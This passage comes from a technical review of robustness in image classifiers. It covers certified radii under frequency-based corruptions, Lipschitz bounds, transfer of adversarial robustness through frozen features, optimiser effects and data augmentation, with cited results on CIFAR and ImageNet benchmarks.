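- The low-frequency group contained brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

Sun and colleagues measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero for misclassified images. The classifiers performed well under high-frequency corruptions, but low-frequency corruptions at the highest severity reduced the average radius by up to 54 per cent. Networks trained for empirical robustness kept high accuracy on all three groups of corruptions, so the difficulty of the corruptions alone does not explain the drop.

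Sun and colleagues added single-frequency wave patterns of norm 4 to the test images to check whether the pattern held beyond the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies and was much larger for high ones. The certificates do not cover perturbations this large, so the result does not contradict them.

Training on Gaussian noise without smoothing has a similar effect. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that both this and adversarial training improved accuracy on all the noise corruptions and many of the blurs, but reduced it on fog and contrast. The gains are therefore not confined to high-frequency noise. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, so it does less harm to a classifier that has stopped relying on them. (Sun and colleagues saw certified radii shrink under blur, but they were comparing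 blurred pictures with clean ones, not one training method with another.)

The strength of the training noise also matters. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that training with Gaussian noise of one well-chosen standard deviation improved average accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C, where several earlier studies had found little or no benefit. This average can rise even if accuracy on fog and contrast falls, so the two results are compatible.

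The file format can also affect the comparison, because ImageNet-C images are stored as JPEGs and compression alters the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) therefore tested networks on both the stored files and corruptions generated in memory.

There is less evidence on geometric changes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) added a regulariser based on Gaussian noise to networks adversarially trained against Euclidean perturbations. It tested them on CIFAR-10 with attacks that search for the most harmful version of each kind of change. At one setting, the regulariser raised accuracy from 67.5 to 72.9 per cent under JPEG attacks, but only from 62.9 to 63.7 per cent under elastic distortion. Under snow, accuracy fell from 89.3 to 88.9 per cent. Under another geometric attack, which displaces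 pixels by small amounts, accuracy rose from 5.3 to 10.0 per cent, so the network remained very vulnerable. This fits the theory, since such displacements can move a picture a long way in pixel space.

### Why noise and fog differ

A two-number example shows the same behavior. Let a be the strength of a low-frequency pattern in a picture and b the strength of a high-frequency one. A clean cat has a = 3 and b = 0.3, and a clean dog has a = −3 and b = −0.3. An unconstrained classifier might use the score a + 10b, which relies equally on both patterns. If the weight vector's length is limited to 1, the largest margin comes from weights proportional to (3, 0.3), which give the score 0.995a + 0.0995b.

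| Picture of a cat | Score a + 10b | Score 0.995a + 0.0995b |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 3.01 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 in a and b | Negative for 12% of copies | Almost never negative |
| Blur that removes b | 3 | 2.99 |
| Fog that lowers a by 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.47 |

The constrained classifier withstands noise and blur better because it hardly uses b. It fails in fog because b has too little influence on its output to outweigh the change in a.

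*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* reports that the energy of natural images falls roughly as a power of spatial frequency, whereas white noise has the same energy at every frequency. Noise therefore obscures the faint high-frequency signals first, and a network needs steep slopes to use those signals. The thesis also describes an experiment with CIFAR-10 images from which a filter had removed the highest frequencies. Both the steepest measured gradient and the product of the layer norms increased as the filter let through more high-frequency content. This supports the link between fine detail and steepness. But the experiment changed the images and left the networks unconstrained, so it does not show that a Lipschitz limit would make a network ignore fine detail.

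The thesis also bounds the Lipschitz constant of a score f by splitting f into waves:

L ≤ ∫ 2π‖ζ‖ |f̂(ζ)| dζ,

where |f̂(ζ)| is the amplitude of the wave with frequency ζ. In one dimension, the wave c sin(2πωx) has a maximum slope of 2πωc, so a fast wave contributes more than a slow one of the same height. For a smooth bump in two dimensions, the bound is about twice the true constant.

However, ζ describes how fast the score oscillates as the input changes, which is different from spatial frequency. If s is the mean brightness of a picture, the score cos(100s) oscillates very fast but responds only to the lowest spatial frequency. The proof of a later result in the thesis, about removing a band of spatial frequencies from a picture, fails because it treats the two kinds of frequency as the same. The bound on L is sound, but it does not explain why noise and fog have different effects. The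 energy of images at each spatial frequency is a better explanation.

### Agreement between copies

None of these studies compares the measured variance of a score across augmented copies with the bound ‖w‖²L² tr Cov(t). The closest measurements are of how far the features move and how often the label changes.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* used a penalty on feature changes larger than 0.032 times the change in pixels. For pairs of images that differed by Gaussian noise, the ratio of feature change to pixel change averaged 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. It exceeded the target for 25 per cent of the MNIST pairs and 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pairs. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 average was 0.200. Strengthening the penalty tenfold from that level lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.1 to 75.5 per cent, and strengthening it a hundredfold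 lowered accuracy by 11 points.

A penalty's target cannot replace L in a variance bound. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared movement of the features was at least 6.4 times what the target Lipschitz constant of 0.032 would allow, so a bound that used the target could be false. The measured average ratio cannot replace L either, because L can be much larger. For example, a linear feature map that responds to only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space would have an average ratio of 0.081 under random noise if its Lipschitz constant were about 5.6, or 70 times that average.

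For labels, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, define a classifier's roughness as the share of predictions that change under random noise of a fixed length. This directly measures agreement between noisy copies, but they propose it as an estimate of the probability that at least one perturbation up to that length changes the label. They argue that sampling the surface of a high-dimensional ball is enough because almost all of the ball's volume lies near its surface. That is true of the volume, but a random point on the surface is usually far from the worst one, as in the earlier 32-by-32 example.

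Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how stable predicted labels are under small, ordinary perturbations, using ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. Larger networks were more stable, but a defence against adversarial perturbations improved stability even more. Training against worst-case perturbations can therefore also improve stability under ordinary ones.

### Frozen features with a linear predictor

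Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, tested an inequality close to the variance bound, but for attacks. They froze a feature map φ and trained only a linear head for a new task. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation δ changes the score of class k by at most ‖w_k‖ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score, so

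average increase in loss ≤ 2 max‖w_k‖ × average of the largest feature movement.

Feature movement was measured with attacks instead of bounded with L, so the test leaves out the Lipschitz step. Both feature maps were adversarially trained. Intel Image contains photographs of scenes. The last column of the table gives the share of images whose margins were large enough, relative to the measured feature movement, to satisfy a sufficient condition for robustness. The table divides both sides of this condition by 2 max‖w_k‖.

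| Feature map trained on | New task | Increase in loss | Bound | Accuracy under attack | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |
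| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The inequality held every time, but the bound was 12 to 55 times too high. A global Lipschitz constant would make it even looser. Every image that satisfied the condition withstood the attacks, though many robust images did not satisfy it. None of these figures is a certificate, because an attack may miss the largest feature movement.

A feature map can also be much more sensitive on images unlike its training data. Under attack, the features of the ImageNet network moved by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues had enlarged the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images to the network's input size. Measuring local sensitivity only on ImageNet would not have revealed this difference.

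For the CIFAR-100 feature map, weight decay on the head reduced the average increase in loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.74 to 0.46. The largest weight norm also fell, from 4.4 to 2.1, so smaller scores may explain much of the improvement.

Freezing φ preserves more robustness than training it further only in some cases. With the CIFAR-100 network, a frozen φ gave 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.9 per cent when the whole network was trained further. With the ImageNet network, further training raised accuracy under attack from 15.8 to 38.4 per cent. Freezing therefore seems safer when the features are already steady on the new images.

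Other studies support the link between the robustness of a feature map and that of the classifiers built on it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that, across several pretrained networks, vulnerability to attack on ImageNet correlated strongly with vulnerability on new tasks with a linear predictor. Attacks designed for each image reduced the performance of MoCo v3, one of the more robust networks, by 54 per cent on ImageNet and 56 per cent on the new tasks.

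*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that, with fixed rather than random noise, a linear predictor on features from image generators still needed robust training to be competitive. Earlier evidence that such features offer robustness without adversarial training came from a classifier that adds random noise at test time, which can make attacks look weaker than they are.

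Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, bound the increase in loss under attack using an adversarial contrastive loss, which rewards similar features for an image and its attacked version. If C is the Lipschitz constant of the new task's loss with respect to the features, τ the contrastive temperature and M the number of comparison images, the increase is at most

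C √(2 − 2τ(ln(M + 1) − contrastive loss)).

With τ = 0.1 and M = 999, this is 0.79C even if the contrastive loss is zero, so the formula cannot show that the features are perfectly robust. Liu and colleagues improved robustness in their experiments by training a small network to process images before they reach a frozen model.

An earlier study required smoothness only across augmented copies. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured the Lipschitz behaviour of modern networks and found it poor, so they looked for a weaker assumption. They studied supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images with the same label and can make them identical, erasing differences within a class. Their loss spreads out images of the same class but keeps copies of each image together with the term

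E‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² / (2τ).

The average prediction variance of a linear predictor is at most 2τ‖w‖² times this term. The full method was on average 11.1 percentage points better than supervised contrastive learning at distinguishing subclasses within the training labels, and it raised accuracy on the worst-performing groups by 4.7 points. However, it also included an autoencoder, and neither test measured stability across copies.

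The choice of optimiser can affect robustness. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained with Muon, which sets all the non-zero singular values of each update to 1, were more accurate on ImageNet-C than networks with the same architectures trained with Adam or ordinary gradient descent. Linear classifiers using the Muon-trained networks' frozen features also performed better on new tasks. Muon limits the updates rather than the network's Lipschitz constant, although other researchers have shown that, combined with weight decay, it implicitly limits the spectral norms of the weights. Ruan and colleagues attribute the robustness to larger margins, which they found at nearly every layer.

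### Augmentation as the alternative

If the corruption is known in advance, training on examples of it is a simple alternative to a Lipschitz constraint. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained on partly blurred CIFAR-10 images had much lower loss on blurred test images than networks trained on little or no blur.

Augmentation is less dependable against adversarial attacks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested five newer methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, alone and in combination, with ten different probabilities of applying them. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutOut erases a patch, CutMix pastes in a patch from another image, Manifold MixUp blends features inside the network, and the fifth method adds generated images. Earlier studies had usually combined these methods with classical augmentations, such as flips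 and rotations, and tested only one probability. The newer methods improved adversarial robustness only when combined with classical augmentations, and could reduce it when used alone. The probability also had a significant effect.

One possible reason is that the variance penalty relies on all copies of an image having the same label. MixUp changes the label along with the image, so it rewards a score that changes steadily between the two images being mixed.

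Augmentation can also offset the weakness of smoothed classifiers at low frequencies. Sun and colleagues developed FourierMix, which randomly alters the strength and position of the waves that make up a training image, and combined it with a penalty on differences between the predictions for noisy copies of the same image. Compared with other augmentation methods, this improved certified robustness by an average of 18.3 per cent on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and 26.3 per cent on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100.
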